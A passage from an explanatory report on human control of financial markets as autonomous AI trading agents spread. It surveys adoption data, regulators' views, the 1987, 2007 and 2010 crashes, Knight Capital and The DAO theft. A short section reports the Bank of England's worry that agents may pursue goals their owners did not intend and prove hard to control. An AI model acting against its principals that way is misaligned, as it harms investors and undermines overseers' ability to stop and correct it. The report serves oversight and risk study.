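# Human control over markets and financial systems run by autonomous AI agents

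## What are AI agents in finance, and what would it mean for people to control them?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. In finance, those actions may include looking up prices, placing and cancelling orders, moving money between accounts or paying bills. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, such as a saver who tells an agent to invest $500 a month or a fund that leaves an agent to buy bonds.

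Computers were trading for decades before such agents existed. A trading algorithm is a program that places orders by following rules its programmers wrote, and in fast trading these programs are still far more common than agents. Agents differ because they can choose their own steps towards a goal. Regulators and researchers worry that people could lose control of markets run largely by such software. That might happen suddenly in a crash or a bank run, through misconduct that agents learn without being taught, or through a slow loss of human influence over where money goes. To judge that worry, readers need to know how markets set prices and how much control people already have over them.

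### How a price forms

Most share and futures exchanges keep an order book, a list of all the standing offers to buy and to sell, sorted by price. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 200 | $10.01 | 200 |
| $9.95 | 300 | $10.05 | 300 |
| $9.80 | 500 | $10.20 | 500 |

The share costs about $10 because the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell nearly meet there, not because anyone set that price. Someone who sells 100 shares at once gets $9.99 for each. Someone who sells 600 at once fills all the orders for 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95, then sells the last 100 at $9.80, for an average of about $9.94. The best offer to buy is now $9.80, roughly 2% lower than before the sale, though nothing about the company has changed.

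Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. Suppose one market maker placed the two best orders on each side of this book. It earns two cents a share each time it buys at $9.99 and sells at $10.01, but it risks the price moving against it between the two trades. Unless it has agreed to keep quoting, it can cancel its orders in a fraction of a second when that risk looks too high. The best offer to buy then drops to $9.80 before anyone has sold anything, and the seller of 600 shares finds buyers for only 500.

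Leverage, investing with borrowed money, can prolong a fall like this. For example, a fund might buy 1,000 shares at $10 each with $2,000 of its own money and $8,000 of borrowed money. Its lender limits its holdings to five times its own money. If the price drops to $9.80, the shares are worth $9,800 and the debt is still $8,000, so the fund's own stake shrinks to $1,800. It can now hold at most five times that, or $9,000, so it must sell $800 worth, about 82 shares. A 2% fall has forced it to sell 8% of its holdings. Five such funds would have to sell about 410 shares, but after the sale of 600 described above, buyers want only 400 more at any price in the book. When forced selling pushes prices down and so forces more selling, it is called a fire sale.

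Several milder cases occurred in real markets in the autumn of 2026. The Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the UK financial system, listed them in its November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). Hedge funds cutting their borrowing helped to push up French government bond yields, which rise as bond prices fall, and amplified a sharp drop in AI companies' shares after the US midterm elections. In South Korea, funds that use leverage to magnify the market's moves showed that they can deepen a fall, because they have to sell after one. The damage did not spread far in any of these episodes, and leverage is enough to explain them without any AI agents.

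### What the software may decide

Suppose a principal wants to sell those 600 shares without driving the price down. A fixed-rule trading algorithm might sell 100 shares every ten minutes and stop if the price falls below $9.80. Its programmers chose the amount, the interval and the stopping price. The algorithm may still do harm when the market behaves in a way they did not foresee, but anyone with the code can read what it will do.

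People choose a learning system's goal (such as the highest average sale price), its data and the actions it is allowed to take. Training then determines which action the system takes in which market conditions. No one wrote the resulting rule, and reading the code will not reveal it, so developers have to test the system to find out how it behaves. Those tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. However, a system trained to time the sale of shares can do nothing else.

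An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives a goal in ordinary words and a set of tools for reaching it. It may decide what to look up, how to break the job into steps and which tool to use next. If its instructions are loose enough, it may also decide whether to sell shares at all. *睡着觉也能炒股？*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the range of instructions that a retail trading agent can take, from "buy $200 of Ford stock", which leaves the agent little to decide, to an options strategy that rotates between positions, which leaves it much more.

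These designs mix in practice. An agent may pick the shares and hand the selling to a fixed-rule algorithm, and a firm may put ordinary, readable limits on either. How much the software decides therefore depends as much on its permissions as on the technology. An agent that must ask before every trade has less power over the market than a crude algorithm that trades a large account unsupervised. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, is concerned about a change in these permissions. Its report *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and expects the risk to shift from harm inside one firm towards harm across the whole system.

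### What control would mean

Human control here means that people can see what agents are doing, set limits on it, stop it in time and repair the damage. Different people hold different parts of this control.

| | User | Firm (broker, bank or fund) | Exchange | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Trades and balance in one account | Its own agents' orders, positions and logs | Every order on its own market, without the reasons for it | Records from firms and exchanges, mostly after the event |
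| Limit | Money in the account, a cap on each trade, approval of trades | Hard limits | Rules on the size and price of orders | Conditions for doing business, such as how much capital a firm must hold |
| Stop | Turning the agent off | Kill switch | Circuit breaker, or cutting off one trading firm | Orders to a firm to cease an activity |
| Repair | Complaints and legal claims | Closing bad positions, paying compensation | Cancelling plainly mistaken trades | Fines and compensation orders; emergency lending, where the supervisor is a central bank |

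A hard limit caps orders, positions or losses. Software outside the AI model enforces the cap, so the model cannot override it. A kill switch cancels the open orders of one trader, algorithm or agent and blocks new ones. A circuit breaker pauses trading in one security or a whole market after a large price move.

Of the four abilities, seeing what the agents are doing is the most divided among different parties. If a thousand agents at fifty firms start selling on the same signal, each user sees one account, each firm sees its own agents, and the exchange sees a surge of sell orders but has to guess at the cause. The supervisor could piece together what happened, but probably not until weeks later.

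People can also give up some of their control over an agent. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage for small investors, announced in September that its customers would be able to set up trading agents inside its app. An agent can use only the money in a separate account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, an arrangement known as a human in the loop, and according to 卜 the customer can also cap the size of a trade. But the customer can turn off the approval requirement at any time. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. A customer who turns off approval and uses Loops could in principle still monitor and stop the agent, but would probably be asleep during overnight trading.

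UK regulators have so far relied on users and firms to control agents. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to work within clear limits that protect consumers. The FCA has also reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This makes managers accountable for agents but doesn't help them see what the agents are doing.

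The four abilities do not include deciding what a share should cost, a power nobody has in an ordinary market. Thousands of people trade for their own reasons, and no one chooses the resulting price. Governments sometimes influence prices, as when a central bank buys bonds, but they do it by trading or by changing the rules, and the market can still move against them. Prices have always moved in ways nobody intended, so people haven't lost control of a market just because agents' trading has this effect. They lose control when they can no longer set and enforce the rules, or step in when something goes wrong.

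On this reading, people still control a market during a crash if someone can halt trading, undo the worst mistakes and reopen, but they may already have lost control of a calm market if nobody could stop it. The Financial Policy Committee sets itself a similar standard for operational failures. According to the Bank of England record, it wants the system to contain disruption, keep critical services going and recover, but doesn't expect its measures to prevent every disruption.

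### How much agents do today

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England and the FCA's fourth survey of the UK industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had agents that support decisions made by people, 46% had agents that can carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with little human involvement as they happen.

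The percentages overlap because one firm may run agents at several levels, and 2% of the 105 firms is about two firms. They also count firms rather than agents, so a bank with one cautious pilot counts as much as a bank with a thousand agents. The most common agents by far were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. The data are self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole industry.

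JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A week later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders did not expect agents to replace them for a long time, because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in saying this, and it is a forecast, but both accounts fit what the firms told the regulators.

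The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That is 58% of all the firms, against the UK survey's 2%. The surveys covered different groups of firms, but such a large gap more likely comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that resets passwords under fixed rules might count as autonomous in one survey but fall well short of broad autonomy in the other. Claims about "autonomous" finance therefore need to specify what the agents may do without asking. A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* falls in between, with over half of firms experimenting with agents and around 21% past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks these 21% are mostly fintechs, young technology-based finance companies, using products built for well-defined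 and repeatable tasks.

The UK survey also gives reason to doubt how well firms can see what their AI systems are doing. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, 凤凰网 reported. Although 94% of firms had AI policies or standards, DIGIT notes that only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including agents, but a firm that takes its supplier's word for how a model behaves is poorly placed to notice when an agent built on that model starts to behave differently.

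Small investors have moved faster than the big institutions. In May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading tools. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for this purpose, and agents were using the tools almost 30 million times a day, an average of about 200 per account. A use can be a price check or an order, so these figures don't show how much agents trade. In September Robinhood also announced in-app agents that need no technical skill, and Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that millions of customers would have access to them. 卜 puts Robinhood's total at about 29 million users, so roughly one in 200 had opened an account for their own agents. 卜 considers it an open question how many ordinary investors will want to hand their trading to a machine.

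Robinhood is giving those agents more opportunities to do harm or good. It plans to offer share trading at weekends, when fewer people are working. It also reportedly plans to offer crypto futures with up to ten times leverage, at which a 10% move in the wrong direction wipes out the customer's whole stake.

None of these numbers measures a share of trading. The UK survey counts firms and Robinhood counts accounts, so neither figure can be compared with the familiar claim that computers carry out much of the trading in shares or futures. That claim covers trading algorithms of every sort, including a great many that follow rules people wrote years ago, so it would be far too high as a measure of trading by AI agents. It does show that markets already let software place many orders at speeds no person can follow.

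### The Financial Policy Committee's assessment

In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions (those whose failure would hurt the whole financial system) to be limited so far, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. Its view is consistent with the 80% in the survey, because most of that 80% is decision support, coding and office work.

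One of the Committee's worries in the Bank of England record is that an agent, or a team of agents, might do something its owners do not want. The Committee noted that agents had become markedly more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control. It expects the risk of misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended, to increase as agents take on more complex tasks with less human involvement. Its fairly conventional remedies are strict control over what an agent can access, monitoring, and rigorous testing, including by outside specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also judged that the UK's regime for critical suppliers would deal with only part of the risk from AI providers.

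The other worry is that many agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than people do now, leaving banks and regulators less time to react when liquidity starts to run short. Business Quarter reports the Committee's view that this could happen even where each system does what its owners intended. Access controls and testing help much less here, since there is no faulty agent to find. Mistakes would also be harder to repair, because after a bad transaction a bank would need to establish which system started it, for whom, and with what authority. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that its regulatory frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

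The Committee cannot judge from experience how likely any of this is, because so few agents with real authority trade in the markets it watches. The Bank is therefore running Project Logos with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. In the project, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets while researchers study how they affect prices and each other.

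## How did automated trading outrun its designers in 1987, 2007 and 2010?

Trading algorithms have a much longer record than AI agents. In October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010, automated trading helped turn ordinary selling into collapses that nobody had planned. Most of the programs did what their designers wanted. The harm came from many of them acting at once, and hardly anyone could see their combined effect at the time.

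### October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance let pension funds hold more shares while, in theory, limiting their losses. A fund used a computer model to decide how to split its money between shares and cash, holding fewer shares as prices fell and more as they rose. No insurance company covered the losses, so the protection worked only if the fund could find buyers whenever the model required a sale.

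If a fund is worth $100 and its owners never want to have less than $90, the $10 difference is the fund's cushion. A simple rule is to hold shares worth five times the cushion, here $50, and keep the other $50 in cash. If shares fall 4%, the fund loses $2 and the cushion shrinks to $8. The rule now allows only $40 of shares, but the fund holds $48, so it must sell $8.

One fund can do this without affecting anyone else. But if funds worth $60 billion all follow the rule, a 4% fall makes them sell $4.8 billion of shares. If each $1 billion sold lowers prices by 0.5%, a figure assumed for illustration, those sales push prices down another 2.4%. The feedback gain is the further fall that a one-unit fall causes, here 2.4 ÷ 4, or 0.6. The extra 2.4% forces more sales, which lower prices by another 1.44%, then 0.86%, and so on, for a total fall of 4% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 10%.

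With $90 billion of funds, the gain would be 0.9 and the formula would turn the 4% fall into 40%. At $100 billion, the gain would reach 1 and the formula would put no limit on the fall. The formula overstates the fall because the funds have fewer shares left to sell after each round. Correcting for that reduces the fall in the $60 billion case to a little over 8%. But the gain still depends on how much money follows the rule, which a fund cannot learn by studying its own model.

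President Reagan asked the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by the banker Nicholas Brady, to investigate the 1987 crash. The task force (1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion in assets, after the total had more than quadrupled during the year. Under a typical model, a fund would sell over 20% of its portfolio after the market fell 10%, close to what the rule in the example requires.

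Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, profited from gaps between the prices of futures and shares. When the insurers' selling made futures cheap relative to shares, the arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall in prices from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

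The decline began with news. On Wednesday 14 October the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers. The insurers' sales then grew day by day, as did most of the daily falls in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies:

| October 1987 | Fall in the Dow | Futures sold by portfolio insurers (value in shares) |
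|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | 95 points (3.8%) | $530 million |
| Thursday 15 | 57 points (2.4%) | $965 million |
| Friday 16 | 108 points (4.6%) | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 | 508 points (22.6%) | $4 billion |

Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

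On Monday morning, sell orders outnumbered buy orders by so much that many New York shares did not open for the first hour. The published index still contained their Friday prices, so futures looked far cheaper than shares. Arbitrageurs rushed to sell shares but got much less for them than they expected. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's *Final Report* (1988) on its own inquiry attributes similar distortions at other points in the two days to trading delays and late price reports. After about 2 p.m., delays in New York's automated order system drove many arbitrageurs away. That removed their buying from the futures market, and S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%.

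The task force thought the financial system came closest to breaking down on Tuesday. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced before the opening that it would supply the system with cash, and the Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour. Then the insurers resumed selling, and futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. False rumours spread that the Chicago exchange's clearinghouse, which guarantees trades, might fail. Two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5 billion the clearinghouse owed them.

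At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. It began a lasting recovery only after large companies announced buybacks of their own shares, eventually worth more than $6 billion. The Dow ended the day up about 100 points, a record gain at the time.

The task force gave the insurers a prominent part in the crash, which seems fair. On Monday they made over 40% of futures sales, excluding those by the exchange's own market makers, but less than a tenth of share sales in New York. Mutual funds also sold heavily to repay customers who were withdrawing money. The insurers' selling that day cannot explain the whole crash, because London's share index had already fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before US exchanges opened.

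Two of the four abilities that make up human control, seeing and limiting, failed first. Nobody capped how much money followed the strategy, and the promise of protection had encouraged funds to buy more shares. The task force worked out who had sold what only after the crash. People could still stop the programs. One fund sold shares in 13 batches of almost $100 million each on Monday, then called off the rest at about 2 p.m. But the exchanges and the Federal Reserve had no joint plan for stopping the market or repairing the damage, so they improvised both.

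### August 2007: many funds, similar positions

On 7 and 8 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history were suffering record losses while US share prices rose slightly. These were quantitative funds, which used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds more to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the funds held equal amounts of each, a rise or fall in the whole market was supposed to have little effect on them.

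Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. In 2006 its returns typically varied by about half a percent a day. On 7, 8 and 9 August 2007 it lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%.

Real funds used leverage, which made such losses much larger. If the simulated fund had bought $100 million of shares and sold $100 million short for every $25 million of its own money, it would have lost just over a quarter of its capital in three days. On Friday 10 August it would have gained 23.67%, but many managers had already cut their positions, so the rebound helped them little.

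Khandani and Lo suggest that the trouble began outside these strategies, when a large fund or bank, perhaps short of cash after losses on US mortgages, had to get rid of a portfolio quickly. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. This caused losses at other funds with similar holdings, which cut their own positions to stay within limits set by their lenders or by themselves, setting off a fire sale. Prices swung back on Friday, either because the selling ran out or because new buyers spotted the bargains.

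The funds resembled each other because they based their models on the same historical data and many used the same commercial risk software. They had also taken on more leverage as competition reduced their profits. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, so matching the earlier return took more than four times the leverage. The same strategy was barely affected in August 1998, even though the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. This suggests that by 2007, trouble in one market had become more dangerous to funds in another.

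This account is inferred from prices, and the rebound is the best evidence for it, because shares that fall on bad news about companies do not usually recover within days. In a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to trace the main wave of selling to the morning of Monday 6 August, after a smaller one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August. They also found signs that traders acting as market makers had pulled back starting on 8 August, just when the funds most needed someone to trade with. They still called their conclusions speculative.

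Here the limits worked at each fund but made matters worse for the group. A manager who cuts positions after a large loss is being prudent, but if fifty managers with the same shares do it together, each one's sales add to the others' losses. The main failure was not seeing this danger. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should have been practically impossible under the firm's models. The models had evidently left out the danger that many other funds held the same positions. Khandani and Lo assumed in their first paper that insiders knew what had happened, but by their second they doubted that even insiders had understood the wider picture.

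The ability to stop trading was of little use. A rule that halts trading when a share index plunges would not have taken effect on 7 or 8 August 2007. Nobody reversed the losses of investors whose funds had sold before that Friday.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. It started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only electronically. The official account comes from the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

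Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the firm, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company said that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market.

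The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a rule usually keeps a big sale from standing out. If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. But if fast traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000 in a minute, the program would try to sell 4,500, even though no new investor had arrived to hold them. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

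The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Liquidity took longer to return. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between the best buy and sell prices soon closed, but the book still held far fewer orders than before.

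The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and there were now very few buyers for those shares. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price still stood.

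Kirilenko and colleagues studied E-mini trading records that identified each account and concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not start the crash but made it worse. When only a few buy orders remained at the best price, these programs tended to fill them first and then place their own orders at the next price down. On a calm day, this speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds. During the crash, it used up the remaining buy orders faster and left ordinary market makers holding contracts that were losing value.

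This supports the official account but is not independent of it, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the same research. Records of completed trades also could not show orders that were cancelled before they traded. Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. It said he used a program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, at successive prices in the E-mini book, and that on the day of the crash the program had been running for more than two hours just before the price plunged.

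According to a passage from the criminal complaint quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, Sarao's orders made up an estimated 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders in the book between 11:17 a.m. and 1:40 p.m. If those are Chicago times, as seems likely, the period ended at 2:40 p.m. in New York, about eight minutes after the big sale began and five minutes before the low. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

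Sarao's guilt does not settle what caused the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that his conduct that day did not cause it, because he did the same thing thousands of times. That shows that spoofing was not enough by itself to crash the market, but it may still have helped on a day when buyers were already scarce. The CFTC's expert witness took that view, according to Lofchie in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, though the witness was supporting the case against Sarao. The timing also suggests a supporting role, because the layered orders had apparently gone before the last minutes of the fall.

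Before anyone had accused Sarao, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit", and he was probably right. Nervous investors, a large sale with no minimum price, fast traders competing for the last buyers and an order book full of false orders could each have been harmless on another day.

The safeguard on futures was the only control that worked in time. The seller's program lacked an obvious limit, a price below which it would stop and wait for a person to decide. Regulators later introduced trading halts for individual shares, as they had for the whole market after 1987. Every trader in the market had been able to see Sarao's orders, but the authorities took almost five years to charge him.

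### What carries over to AI agents

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written, and in 2007 people still made many of the decisions to sell. But feedback between falling prices and selling requires only that sellers with enough money react to a fall by selling more, whether a formula, an AI agent or a frightened person makes the choice. Agents could therefore cause a slide like that of 1987. These cases cannot show how likely that is, because the strength of the feedback would depend on how similarly agents react, especially if many run on the same AI models.

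The famous failures of 1987, 2007 and 2010 don't show how often automated trading goes wrong. Sarao tried to manipulate the E-mini futures market tens of thousands of times, but it had only one flash crash.

Fixed rules also made these programs easier to investigate than agents may be. Because portfolio insurance ran on formulas, the task force could calculate that, on the Friday evening, the insurers still had more than $8 billion to sell. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC could describe the 2010 selling program's instructions in a sentence. A supervisor of agents that choose their own steps would have only estimates of their behavior from testing.

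An agent might behave better than these programs did. The 2010 program ignored price, whereas an agent with the same job could notice that buyers were disappearing and wait. But a better understanding of the market can also make a fall worse. In 1987, some traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers because they knew what was happening. An agent whose goal is profit could reach the same conclusion and sell sooner.

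People restored order in 1987 partly because the stock exchange closed. Trading stopped at 4 p.m. on Monday and resumed at 9:30 the next morning, so the Federal Reserve had more than 17 hours to decide what to announce. In 2010 there was no time for such a decision, so an automatic pause in trading handled the emergency and people cancelled trades afterwards. Agents that trade through nights and weekends, as Robinhood plans to let its customers' agents do, would also remove the overnight break.

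## What happened when a program or a self-executing contract could not be stopped in time?

A single faulty or badly designed program can do great damage even if no other traders behave the same way. Between 2012 and 2025, a broker's order software, an investment fund written in code, a stablecoin and the automatic selling systems of several crypto exchanges all kept running while people watched the losses grow. None was an AI agent, but all moved money without a person approving each step, as AI agents may. How much people lost depended on who could stop the software and how quickly they acted.

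### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The fault had been in the router for years. Until 2003 Knight used a feature called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software, but it left Power Peg on its servers and did not retest it. The feature could still run, but it would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

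In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let customers use a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. To switch the new code on, Knight reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that it meant to delete. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. If a customer wanted 100 shares, any of the seven updated servers would buy 100 and stop, but the eighth would start Power Peg and keep buying.

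On 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30. The e-mails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

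Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, but they could not tell where the positions came from. The unwanted shares were building up in an account that also received positions from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, had no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

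The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Going back to the previous version is a sensible response to most bad updates, but here the previous version contained the fault, so new orders set off Power Peg on those seven servers too.

Knight had the authority to disconnect its own router and could have done so without understanding the fault, but it had no procedure for when staff should do it. Disconnecting would also have interrupted service to customers, which may explain why staff looked for a repair first. With a hard limit, staff would not have had to decide. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

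Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and took a smaller loss of nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges.

### The DAO, 2016

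A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them by itself when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger of who owns what, with copies on many computers. Normally no one can cancel a payment once the ledger has recorded it.

The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) was an investment fund built as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. By late May 2016 it held 11.5 million ether, worth $150 million and 16% of all ether, according to Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). The article warned that the fund's voting rules gave investors reasons not to vote honestly.

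Warnings about the code were also circulating. On 12 June, the fund's promoters announced that a newly discovered type of bug put "No DAO funds at risk", according to R Street's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance*. Five days later, a thief used that type of bug to steal part of the fund.

The computer scientist Emin Gün Sirer, who helped write the call for a moratorium, compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before updating the customer's balance. Suppose an investor entitled to 100 ether asked to leave the fund. The contract would check the balance, pay out 100 ether and only then set the balance to zero. The thief used a program that requested the money again before the contract reached the last step. Because the recorded balance had not changed, the contract kept paying. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster,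 it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) puts the theft at roughly $60 million.

People spotted the theft while it was happening, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, posted a warning the same day. He explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the thief could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days, because the fund's rules sent departing investors' money into a "child" fund with a waiting period. Sirer had considered these obstacles to withdrawal a danger to investors, but they now gave everyone else time to respond.

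A group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining money, originally worth about $100 million, into a fund of their own. Meanwhile, developers prepared a freeze. Under it, miners, whose computers add transactions to the ledger, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds.

Two days before the freeze was due to start, Hacking Distributed (2016) warned that it would expose the network to a new kind of attack. Ethereum charges a fee for every step of computation, which makes it expensive to flood the network with useless work. Under the freeze, however, miners could run a long program, find that it broke the new rule and discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could therefore slow the whole network without paying. *Security Alert*, a notice on Ethereum's official blog (Lange, 2016), rated the problem's likelihood and severity as high.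 As at Knight, a hurried repair to a running system had created a new risk.

That left a hard fork, which Fortune (2016) called "the nuclear option". A hard fork changes the ledger's rules in a way that older software will not accept. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said that no single body, including itself, could decide whether to fork. According to *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), an online vote would set the default in one of the main Ethereum programs, but users could still choose the other option.

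On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the friendly hackers' funds into a contract that repaid investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners had adopted the change. Others kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Ethereum Classic is worth less than 1% as much as Ethereum.

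Some people opposed the rescue on principle. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd asked what Buterin would say to an FBI or Russian agent who wanted the next freeze. Todd also doubted that anyone could measure whether "the community" supported a fork. The objection is fair, because a group able to return stolen money can also take money from its rightful owner. Users can limit that power by staying on the old ledger, but this helps little if nearly everyone else leaves.

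The DAO's investors were also lucky. The stolen ether stayed in a known place for a month, and it was about 5% of all ether, so almost everyone who used Ethereum had a reason to care. A smaller theft, or one where the thief could spend the money at once, would probably not have been reversed.

### Terra, May 2022

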